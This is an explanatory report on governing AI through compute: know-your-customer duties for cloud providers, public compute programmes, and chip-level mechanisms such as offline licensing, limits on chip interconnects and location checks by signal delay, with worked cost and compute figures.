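# Conditioning access to compute on verified usage controls and joint approval of spending

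## What it means to attach a condition to compute

Compute, short for computing power, is what AI developers use to train and run their models. A few very large companies own enough of it, but most developers get it from a cloud company that rents out machines, a chip seller, a government with a national research computer, or a donor who pays the bill. Any of these providers can attach a usage condition, a rule on what the recipient may do with the compute. A government might give a university free machine time for medical research only. A chip seller might sell only to buyers who promise not to resell the chips.

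People have long attached conditions to gifts and loans, and those conditions often fail. Compute might be different because it comes from physical machines that stay in one place, draw a lot of power and can be switched off. People disagree about how much these features help to enforce conditions, and this depends a good deal on exactly what the recipient is given.

### Chips and clusters

AI models run on specialised processors, most of which are called GPUs because they descend from graphics chips. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single machine.

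A cluster does two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces the model. The chips process an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A training run takes vastly more compute than an answer, but people ask for so many answers that inference accounts for most AI compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the first full statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware. The paper estimates that a single running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips.

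Training also needs faster connections between chips, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and sit idle when the connection is slow. Much inference can run on smaller, more loosely connected groups. Rental prices reflect this difference. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that in December 2026 Elon Musk said prices were rising for large blocks of chips with high-quality networking and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000, where network speed matters little. His company SpaceX rents compute to others and also rents it from them. He was looking for outside chips to run inference so that SpaceX could keep more of its own supercomputer for training.

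### Why a provider can withhold compute

Sastry and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the owner cannot retrieve the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Compute is different because while one user has an hour on a chip, nobody else can have that hour.

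Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. A standard server with eight H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 such chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The building that houses it can cost several billion dollars and requires permits and a power connection. Compute is even easier to count, because chips are separate units with measurable speeds. Buyers and sellers already treat chip time as a commodity. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service reports prices for power and natural gas, began to publish daily prices for an hour on each of four Nvidia chips. Whoever possesses a chip can also stop everyone else from using it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply.

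Sastry and colleagues add to these properties that very few firms can make the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief that makes the same argument to diplomats, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent.

The physical facts establish how much compute there is and who has it, but not what the user is doing with it. Some data centres may also be hard to find because they are underground or inside other industrial plants, as Sastry and colleagues concede. More seriously, finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on it. For that, the owner has to monitor its customers' work and report on it, which raises privacy concerns.

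A training run produces a model, which is a file that can be copied freely, like data and algorithms. A provider can stop a run while it is in progress, but once the recipient has finished training and taken the model elsewhere, the provider can no longer restrict its use by withholding compute, unless the recipient comes back for compute to run it.

### Four things a provider can hand over

Money is the simplest thing to give. A foundation that sends a laboratory $20 million can ask for receipts, hold back the next instalment and, if the contract allows, sue to get the money back. But it cannot stop a payment from the laboratory's own account, and it can see what the money bought only if the laboratory lets it.

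Credits are a prepaid balance with a cloud company. The recipient can spend them only on that company's services, so the donor at least knows that the credits were spent on computing. The donor and the cloud company are often separate organizations. In that case, the donor writes the terms, but the cloud company holds the account records and can close the account, so the donor needs its cooperation to enforce them. Governments like credits because running them requires no new institution, though Sastry and colleagues point out that credits can also entrench the largest cloud companies.

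When a customer rents machine time, the chips stay in the provider's building. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers reserve machines for a future date and places those machines close together in one networked cluster, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. When the reserved period ends, AWS shuts down whatever is still running, according to Futurum Group's *AWS Serves Up NVIDIA GPUs for Short-Duration AI/ML Workloads*. It doesn't need a court order or the customer's consent. A provider always has the technical power to stop a rental early, but its right to do so depends on the contract. Musk has said that SpaceX's rental agreements are fairly short and that either side can end them, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. A provider that has sold a fixed term and taken payment may not have the right to end it early.

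Finally, a provider can sell or give away the chips. The recipient then controls who can use them, and the seller no longer has access. The seller can do little beyond refusing further sales, withholding repairs and software updates, or turning to a court or a government, unless it has built into the chip a function that reports or limits its use (a hardware-enabled mechanism). Regulators have found that they need separate rules for chips sold and chips rented. In November 2026 the US government required permission for shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia and, as a separate measure, announced curbs on data centres that rent chips remotely to Chinese firms, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

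### The four parts of a condition

An enforceable condition on compute needs a rule that defines the permitted uses, a check on what the recipient is doing, a sanction for violations, and a clear decision-maker who settles whether the recipient complied. "For research only" is not enforceable on its own because it doesn't define research or supply the other three parts. An arrangement can be strong in one of these four parts and lack another. Many grant agreements have a careful rule and a court to appeal to, but no check beyond a report the recipient writes about itself.

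The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposed scheme that has all four parts. The rule is that developers would have to notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The check is that the compute provider would confirm the notification before giving access to its machines. The sanction is that a developer without a notification would get no large-scale access. The decision-maker is the least settled part. The provider would confirm only that the paperwork is in order, so the scheme would also need a licensing authority if anyone were to judge whether the training run is a good idea. The Board also notes that developers can avoid hardware-based checks by renting machines in another country, which applies to this scheme too.

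Rules about how much compute a customer uses are much easier to check than rules about what the compute is used for. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations). A cloud company can roughly estimate whether a customer is near that threshold from the number of chips and hours on the bill. It can't check a rule against designing weapons this way, because two runs with identical bills can have different purposes.

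The most important feature of a sanction is its timing. Refusing access to compute beforehand or cutting it off partway through prevents the recipient from completing the training run. A penalty imposed after the run may deter future recipients, but the penalized recipient already has the model.

The decision may rest with the provider alone, a regulator, or several named parties who jointly approve each large use or expense. This last arrangement is called a joint decision right. Each party has a veto if all must agree, but not if, for example, three out of five are enough. In that case, engineers can have a machine enforce the count with a threshold signature, a cryptographic signature that is valid only when enough of the parties take part.

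### A month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a provider makes 10,000 chips available for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that the recipient gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, which gives

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations,

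or about a tenth of the reporting line in the executive order. In chip-hours the same loan is 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million. The chips alone would draw close to 13 megawatts, going by the figure for a box of eight.

The provider can read chip-hours off its own records. The number of operations also depends on that 40 per cent, which the bill does not show. If the recipient manages only 20 per cent because its software is bad, the same 7.2 million chip-hours yield half as many operations.

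Completed H100 rentals at neoclouds, the smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. AWS charged $5.97 for reserved machines that month, according to an updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

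| Price per chip-hour, October 2026 | Cost of 7.2 million chip-hours | What $20 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74, completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $19.7 million | 7.3 million chip-hours, 1.05 × 10^25 operations |
| $3.53, median advertised (EconoTimes) | $25.4 million | 5.7 million chip-hours, 8.2 × 10^24 operations |
| $5.97, reserved at AWS (IntuitionLabs) | $43.0 million | 3.4 million chip-hours, 4.8 × 10^24 operations |

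These prices come from different kinds of sales, and probably none matches what a provider would charge for 10,000 well-connected chips in one place, given what Musk says about large blocks. They are enough to show that $20 million doesn't buy a fixed amount of compute.

The exchange rate between dollars and compute also changes over time. In the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a blended H100 rental price falls from $6.62 per chip-hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. At those prices, $20 million buys 3 million and 7.1 million chip-hours respectively. AWS prices rose for part of that period and afterwards. An example purchase from March 2025 in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* comes to $3.93 per chip-hour, and the same page lists $5.19 for US regions ahead of an update due in October 2026. A recipient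 who wants the model's output rather than machine hours faces a different price, because sellers charge for output by the token, a fragment of text. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

If partners agree that any expense above $5 million needs everyone's approval, the amount of computing a member can buy without approval depends on the market price. At $2.74 per chip-hour, a member can run 1.8 million chip-hours without asking anybody. At $5.97, the limit is about 840,000. If the partners set the limit in chip-hours instead, the amount of computing stays fixed and its cost varies.

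### Where people disagree

People who have thought about attaching conditions to compute disagree about whether a condition changes what the recipient does and whether anyone can check that the recipient kept to it. The condition may change nothing if the recipient has other chips or money and moves them to the forbidden work, which economists call fungibility. Chip-hours are easy to count, but most of the conditions people care about concern what the compute is used for, and recipients have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, for not letting a provider look.

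It matters who holds the power to refuse compute, because a provider that can cut off a dangerous project can also cut off a competitor. This is a practical concern: SpaceX, which has its own chatbot, rents compute to Anthropic and Google, which make competing ones. Requiring several parties to approve makes it harder for one of them to abuse the power, but if approval must be unanimous, any one of them can hold up work that all the others want.

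## The case for supplying compute only under conditions

Lennart Heim, Janet Egan, Girish Sastry and a few other researchers argue that a cloud company can hold large users to precise terms and enforce them at any point while the work is running, because it keeps control of the machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a know-your-customer duty for companies that rent out AI chips, modelled on the rules for banks. Banks have to establish who a client is and who owns or controls it, and report suspicious activity.

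### From the first order to the cut-off

The duty would apply only above a threshold. Egan and Heim first suggested the amount of compute used for the largest models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. They wanted the government to review the figure regularly, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, while better defences against misuse might justify a higher limit. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department later that year, Heim and Egan (2023) backed the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. They calculated that a customer would need 48,000 H100s for 60 days to reach that threshold and would pay at least $350 million. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, the same chip-hours would cost about $190 million.

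Anyone who wants that much compute has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the provider can run its checks before it signs. For customers who buy in instalments instead, the provider would keep a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. The recipient with 10,000 chips in the earlier example would set off the first warning after just under five months and the second in the eighth month, and would cross the threshold in the tenth. If the provider had not finished its checks by then, it would cut off access.

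For the checks, the customer supplies proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The customer also says what the compute is for. The provider compares the answers with government registers and sanctions lists. The provider reports the customer to the government if, for example, nobody can tell where the money comes from, or the order is far larger than today's leading models require.

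The provider can also ask for documents about the work. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to submit the results of a model's audit before getting the machines to run it on a large scale. As with notifications, someone other than the cloud company would have to judge the quality of the audit. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose the same check on government notifications as in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme, and would extend it to any approval that a large training run needs. Under a stricter version in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), only verified and approved users could reach the scale needed to train leading models.

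Once the work starts, the provider keeps records and compares them with what the customer said it would do. After a breach, the provider can stop the offending job, slow it down, take away some of the chips, fine the customer or close the account. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when access ends and a process for appeals. They found in 2024 that no US authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

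### Four jobs for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues divide this work into four roles and judge how much of each a cloud company could already do.

| Role | What the cloud company does | What Heim and colleagues thought feasible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects buildings, networks and stored models | Enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not persistent experts |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who used how much | Already routine |
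| Verifying | Checks the customer's identity and its statements about its work | Identity, amount of compute and broad type of work: probably. Training data or safety tests: only by looking at the customer's code and data |
| Enforcing | Limits or ends access | Closing an account: yes. Blocking one particular model: only by looking at the customer's code and data |

Other industries already work this way. Airlines, for instance, check passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse to board some. Securing protects the customer and restricts nobody, but it belongs in the list because a thief who copies a model is not bound by any condition its developer accepted.

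The roles can operate separately. A provider might keep records that nobody opens until there is an accident, or cut off a customer because of police intelligence rather than anything it found itself.

### Renting compared with selling

Heim and Egan argue for working through cloud companies mainly by comparing this approach with export controls on chips. A chip seller can choose the country and the first buyer but can't control who gets the chips after that, whereas a cloud company can recheck its customer's identity at any time.

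A handful of advanced chips gives a Chinese company nothing it could not get at home, but export rules have to restrict even small shipments because buyers can pool them into a cluster. A provider that rents out chips can instead allow small uses and refuse large ones.

The third difference is that a rental is reversible, so a government can wait before restricting it. In 2023 Heim and Egan advised against a general ban on Chinese customers. They proposed refusing large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, and letting others rent while officials monitored the totals. They thought a ban would push customers towards Chinese chips or foreign clouds, where US officials would see less. They also expected American developers to reach each new generation of models first, so the government would learn of any dangers from tests at home and could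 then tighten the rules abroad. The plan is reasonable as long as American developers keep their lead and officials act before a foreign customer finishes its training run.

Heim and Egan argue that renting out compute also gives some control over its end use, because the amount of compute indicates a project's scale and so its potential risk. The comparison is weaker here, because they accept that some specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons need little compute and would stay under the threshold.

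The US government has since adopted part of the idea. Under a November 2026 rule, chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

### Who should write the conditions

A cloud company loses revenue when it refuses a customer access to compute. Sastry and colleagues therefore want the government to decide who gets large amounts of compute and on what terms. The cloud company would only carry out the decision, much as companies already shut down illegal drug markets that use their services.

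Heim and colleagues worry most about providers with a stake in a developer. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both partners profit from fast progress, which gives them a reason to file false reports. Heim and colleagues propose outside inspection, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. A company that uses its own machines would have to count that use as if it were a customer's. Providers that broke the rules could lose their operating licence or their supply of new chips, so their own access to compute would also be conditional.

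Banking history partly supports this distrust. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. Requiring companies to check their customers seems to achieve little until someone makes sure the companies comply.

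*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total compute twice a year, backed by billing records, to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. The cloud companies would still do the counting. Egan and Heim admit that a new regulator would know much less about the technology than the companies it supervised, and would need outside experts to avoid falling under those companies' influence.

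### Privacy

Developers keep some of their most valuable secrets on rented machines, and some cloud companies sell "confidential computing" services designed so that the provider cannot see what customers are running. A rule requiring providers to inspect that work would drive customers away.

Heim and Egan reply that their scheme needs only the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are connected, all of which the provider knows from the order and the bill. The scheme would also affect very few customers, since they counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained models on this scale. They argue that this would limit the cost as well. Know-your-customer rules cost financial companies in the US and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022, but those rules cover every customer. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR mainly protect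 individuals, whereas the customers here are companies.

This is a good answer for a narrow scheme, but an incomplete one, because the provider still collects the home addresses of individual directors and owners. It works less well for broader schemes, such as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal that US cloud companies verify all their foreign customers, whatever their size. Critics objected to that proposal on privacy grounds, and Heim and colleagues do not defend it.

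A scheme that covered inference would be broader still. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the four roles carry over to inference, but the provider would face huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software, whereas training involves long jobs from a few identifiable customers. Some proposals would have cloud companies scan the content of selected customers' work for signs of misuse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with privacy-protecting techniques.

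### Customers who go elsewhere

When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting their deposits into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise spread its work over several cloud providers and stay under the threshold at each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this weakness among the limits of customer checks.

Heim and colleagues would have providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A developer that trains one part of a model at each of several providers in turn needs a very large cluster every time, so its rate of use reveals the training even if no single total does. A limit on each customer's total compute would be easy to evade if providers exchanged no information, so they could also compare lists of customers near the threshold. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would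 let two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest. Competition law may forbid rivals to exchange even this much, and Egan and Heim think Congress might have to give them legal protection.

Customers may also move abroad. Egan and Heim did not expect many to do so at first, because US companies owned most of the world's large data centres. Laws that require data to stay in a particular country and slower responses from distant machines also discourage moving. But they expected unilateral US rules to eventually drive developers to less regulated countries. Heim and Egan add that American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners.

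Heim and colleagues say the scheme depends on other countries adopting it. They would like a body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. But while nearly every government wants to stop terrorists from moving money, some might want to attract AI companies with light rules, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. Heim and colleagues therefore consider a stronger incentive, selling advanced chips only to countries that apply the scheme.

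### Chips as a reward for joining

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops the idea of conditional supply into a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that comply with international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the standards. A country that fell short could regain access by complying.

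Belfield gives two reasons to think the offer would keep its value. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them and then leave. And the supply chain runs through only a few countries, all of them US allies or partners, so the agreement could start with a small group. Countries with strict rules of their own would have another reason to join, because they would not want to export chips to a "compute haven" that undercut them.

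Belfield also expects smuggling, attempts to build independent chip industries and resentment of a system that divides countries into two classes. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, might object. China might too, although the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access to chips that export controls now deny it altogether. The plan assumes that leading models will keep needing more and more compute in large data centres. Belfield concedes that the case for the agreement is much weaker if developers find ways around that need.

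The United States came close to trying such an inducement in January 2025, with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule capped the chips that dozens of countries, including India and Poland, could import. A company from one of these countries could get more than six times its country's cap if the US government certified it, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). To qualify, the company had to review its compliance programme and reconsider its business with countries under US arms embargoes. The offer was never tested. The rule required compliance from 15 May 2025, but the government announced that it would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.

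Other proposals would share compute with poorer countries. Belfield reports that France's national AI commission recommended a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving part of the world's existing capacity for the Global South at subsidised prices, because new data centres there would take years to build. They warn that the organisers would struggle to verify that the compute reached the intended people.

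### What public programmes ask of researchers

Some governments already lend compute to researchers on published terms. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot gives researchers and teachers free access to AI computing. Its 2026 terms give recipients 12 months to use an award and require research products to be "made openly available". The programme publishes recipients' names and details of what they received. Under requirements issued in 2025, users must also work through an eligible organisation "physically based in the U.S." and apply from an institutional email address.

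ACCESS, a US programme that allocates time on research computers, is stricter about purpose. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* limits recipients to work "consistent with the stated allocation request goals" and allows the computers' operators to "regulate, suspend or terminate" access. ACCESS's *Allocations Policies* exclude proprietary and confidential work.

Britain lends compute through its AI Research Resource. A 2026 call from UKRI, the public research funder, is "purely for compute resource", so recipients can't spend the award on salaries. The government's *AI open access call*, updated in September 2026, is for UK-based applicants with projects in priority areas such as nuclear fusion and medical research. Its awards range from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. In another call, UKRI expects applicants to have already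 used a smaller award to prove that their plans are "feasible and scalable".

At the chip speed assumed earlier, even the largest of these awards comes to about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 per cent of the threshold that Heim and Egan backed. That is too little to trigger any of their warnings. The public programmes rely on a proposal beforehand and publication afterwards, which puts little burden on the provider because the recipient produces the evidence. An academic who wants to publish anyway gives up almost nothing by agreeing to these terms, but a company with a product to protect would probably refuse.

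Publication also comes after the compute has been used, and a paper need not mention everything its authors ran. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *Call Instructions* asked for short updates one month and three months into projects meant to last six months. These updates come early enough to stop a project that has departed from its plan, provided the researchers report it.

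## The case for building the conditions into the chips

A chip seller, unlike a cloud company, loses control of the hardware at delivery. Some engineers and policy researchers therefore conclude that the conditions must be built into the chips. They want chips that can prove where they are, or that stop working when the owner breaks the terms.

Government inspectors mostly see boxes and labels, so a replica server could fool them even though it could not answer a cryptographic challenge. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the alleged scheme included showing inspectors replica servers that did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.

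Sellers have already lost track of many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

### What today's chips can already do

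Recent AI chips contain some of the necessary parts. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory, and the chip uses it to sign statements, called attestations, about its identity and software. The H100 also runs firmware, its low-level control software, only if Nvidia has signed it, and it counts its own operations and data transfers.

Nvidia built the signing functions mainly to protect customers' secrets on shared machines, and the counters to help engineers find faults. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that neither is ready to withstand a determined owner with physical access to the chip. The paper rates 20 mechanisms by how close they were to practical use in April 2026, and its ratings for the four that matter most here differ widely.

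| Mechanism | Intended effect | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The chip stops or slows without a fresh licence | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links between chips | Chips cannot form a large, fast cluster | Speculative inside the chip; near-term for limits on cluster size outside it |
| Location checks by signal delay | The chip proves that it is near a known server | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
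| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | A second processor checks the chip's work against rules | Requires R&D |

"Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means that nobody has a clear plan for building it.

### Licences that expire

Offline licensing makes a sold chip more like a rented one. A licensor, either a regulator or the manufacturer, keeps a secret signing key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them, in memory that nobody can rewrite. A renewal would work roughly like this:

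1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensor along with the chip's identity.
2. The licensor decides whether the owner has kept the terms. If so, it signs a licence containing the random number and an allowance of further use.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. It is a small file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection, which is why the scheme is called "offline".
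4. The chip checks the signature and the random number. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence or copying it to other chips.
5. The chip uses up the allowance as it works. When none is left, it stops or slows down until a new licence arrives.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each check the licence separately. Each one controls logic that the chip needs, so removing a few would not let the chip run without a licence. A circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would take 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

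RAND, an American research institute, has described a milder version in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. An owner of 10,000 unlicensed chips would have as much compute as 100 licensed ones provide. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features when customers pay, so the commercial idea is not new.

A licensor can end the use of a chip this way without visiting the data centre. But the licence doesn't show where the chip is or what it is computing, so the licensor has to find that out some other way before deciding whether to renew. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the licensor renew only after auditors have received evidence that the owner kept to the terms.

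The length of the licence determines how quickly the sanction takes effect. Suppose the recipient with 10,000 chips from the earlier example breaks the terms the day after it renews a 90-day licence. It can carry on for almost three months and perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, enough for a large training run. A one-week licence would reduce that to 2.4 × 10^24, but every honest owner would then have to renew every chip weekly, and a short breakdown at the licensor could halt their work.

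Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that a manufacturer could deliver a minimal version as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) still listed offline licensing among the mechanisms that current hardware lacks. The update has to come from the manufacturer, because the chips accept only firmware it has signed. Firmware is also only partly resistant to physical attack, so this version would work better against buyers who fear being caught than against those who don't care.

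Nvidia has so far opposed any remote off-switch. It said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This objection is strong against a secret shutdown command but weaker against an openly documented licence, because the chip then stops when a message fails to arrive and a hacker has no shutdown command to send.

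But the licence creates other risks. Anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who disabled the licensing service for long enough could stop every chip that depends on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the politics harder than the engineering, because many states would refuse to let one foreign government decide whether their data centres run. Designers could divide that power among several governments, but as of April 2026 nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail.

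### Limits on the links between chips

A second approach leaves each chip at full speed but slows its links to other chips, on which large training runs depend.

In a version RAND calls a "fixed set", an authority approves a limited group of chips, called a pod. Chips in the same pod communicate at full speed, but their links to all other chips are slow. One proposal, which came out of a US government request for comment, limits communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte a second. By comparison, the fast links between neighbouring H100s carry 900 gigabytes a second, and a modern network card carries about 100.

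Suppose a chip has to pass on 100 billion numbers at two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes of results. This takes about 0.2 seconds over the fast links, 2 seconds through the network card and 200 seconds at the proposed limit. Real training runs divide this work among many chips, but a developer who had to wait hundreds of times longer at every exchange would need a different training method.

The chips could enforce the boundary by encrypting what they send and sharing the key only with members of the pod. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, and about 0.5 per cent for the slower connection to the wider network. Dedicated circuits might reduce both.

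A link limit is attractive because nobody has to look at the owner's work. It would hardly affect a university with one pod, but a company trying to combine a thousand smuggled pods would hit the limit immediately. However, it restricts harmless projects as much as dangerous ones of the same size. It also does little to restrict inference, since a pod of a few dozen chips can run a copy of a large model.

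Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, using machines on different continents and ordinary internet connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of which limit on communication speed would prevent the largest training runs without crippling legitimate scientific computing. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare nevertheless include limits on bandwidth or delay, while only three include firmware-based offline licensing, which technical progress seems to be weakening more slowly.

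*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggests that manufacturers build location checks into chips, and argues that if a large enough share of chips had them, developers could no longer train across scattered sites. This claim seems too strong, because location checks would make scattered chips much easier to find but wouldn't show which chips are working together.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

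Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the sender. In a location check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and times the reply.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, and the chip needs *p* of them to sign the message, then

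maximum distance = 200 × (*t* − *p*) / 2 kilometres.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that its owner has registered at a data centre across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The reply takes 3 milliseconds, of which signing takes 1. The chip is therefore at most 200 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious checker would assume that the signal moves at the full speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, and that signing takes no time, which raises the limit to only 450 kilometres.

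A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a bad connection. The rule therefore has to require the owner to produce a fast enough reply or explain why there isn't one. The method is also too coarse for some borders. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so the 3-millisecond reply cannot show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Singapore.

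Location reporting can benefit honest chip owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that buyers could use the reports to show that they have not diverted their chips, which might spare them more burdensome checks.

The method is cheap for a chip manufacturer, even at the higher of two published estimates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* puts firmware development at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts setup and maintenance over several years at less than $1 million, with several dozen servers. The estimates aren't independent, because both papers take their figures from the same earlier study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne.

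A chip can respond to a location check only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. The check therefore misses chips that smugglers divert on the way to the data centre, and it does not show what an installed chip is computing. A well-equipped owner might also interfere with the network or a landmark server, though more servers near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip belongs would make that harder.

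This mechanism is the most developed of the four. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on the H100. By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips.

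Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) presents it mainly as a maintenance tool. Customers install a small open-source program that sends data on their chips' temperature, power use, faults and firmware to a service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence does not control the chips. When the software was purely voluntary, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to install it.

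On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service then covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, although the requirement was never meant to cover most of those.

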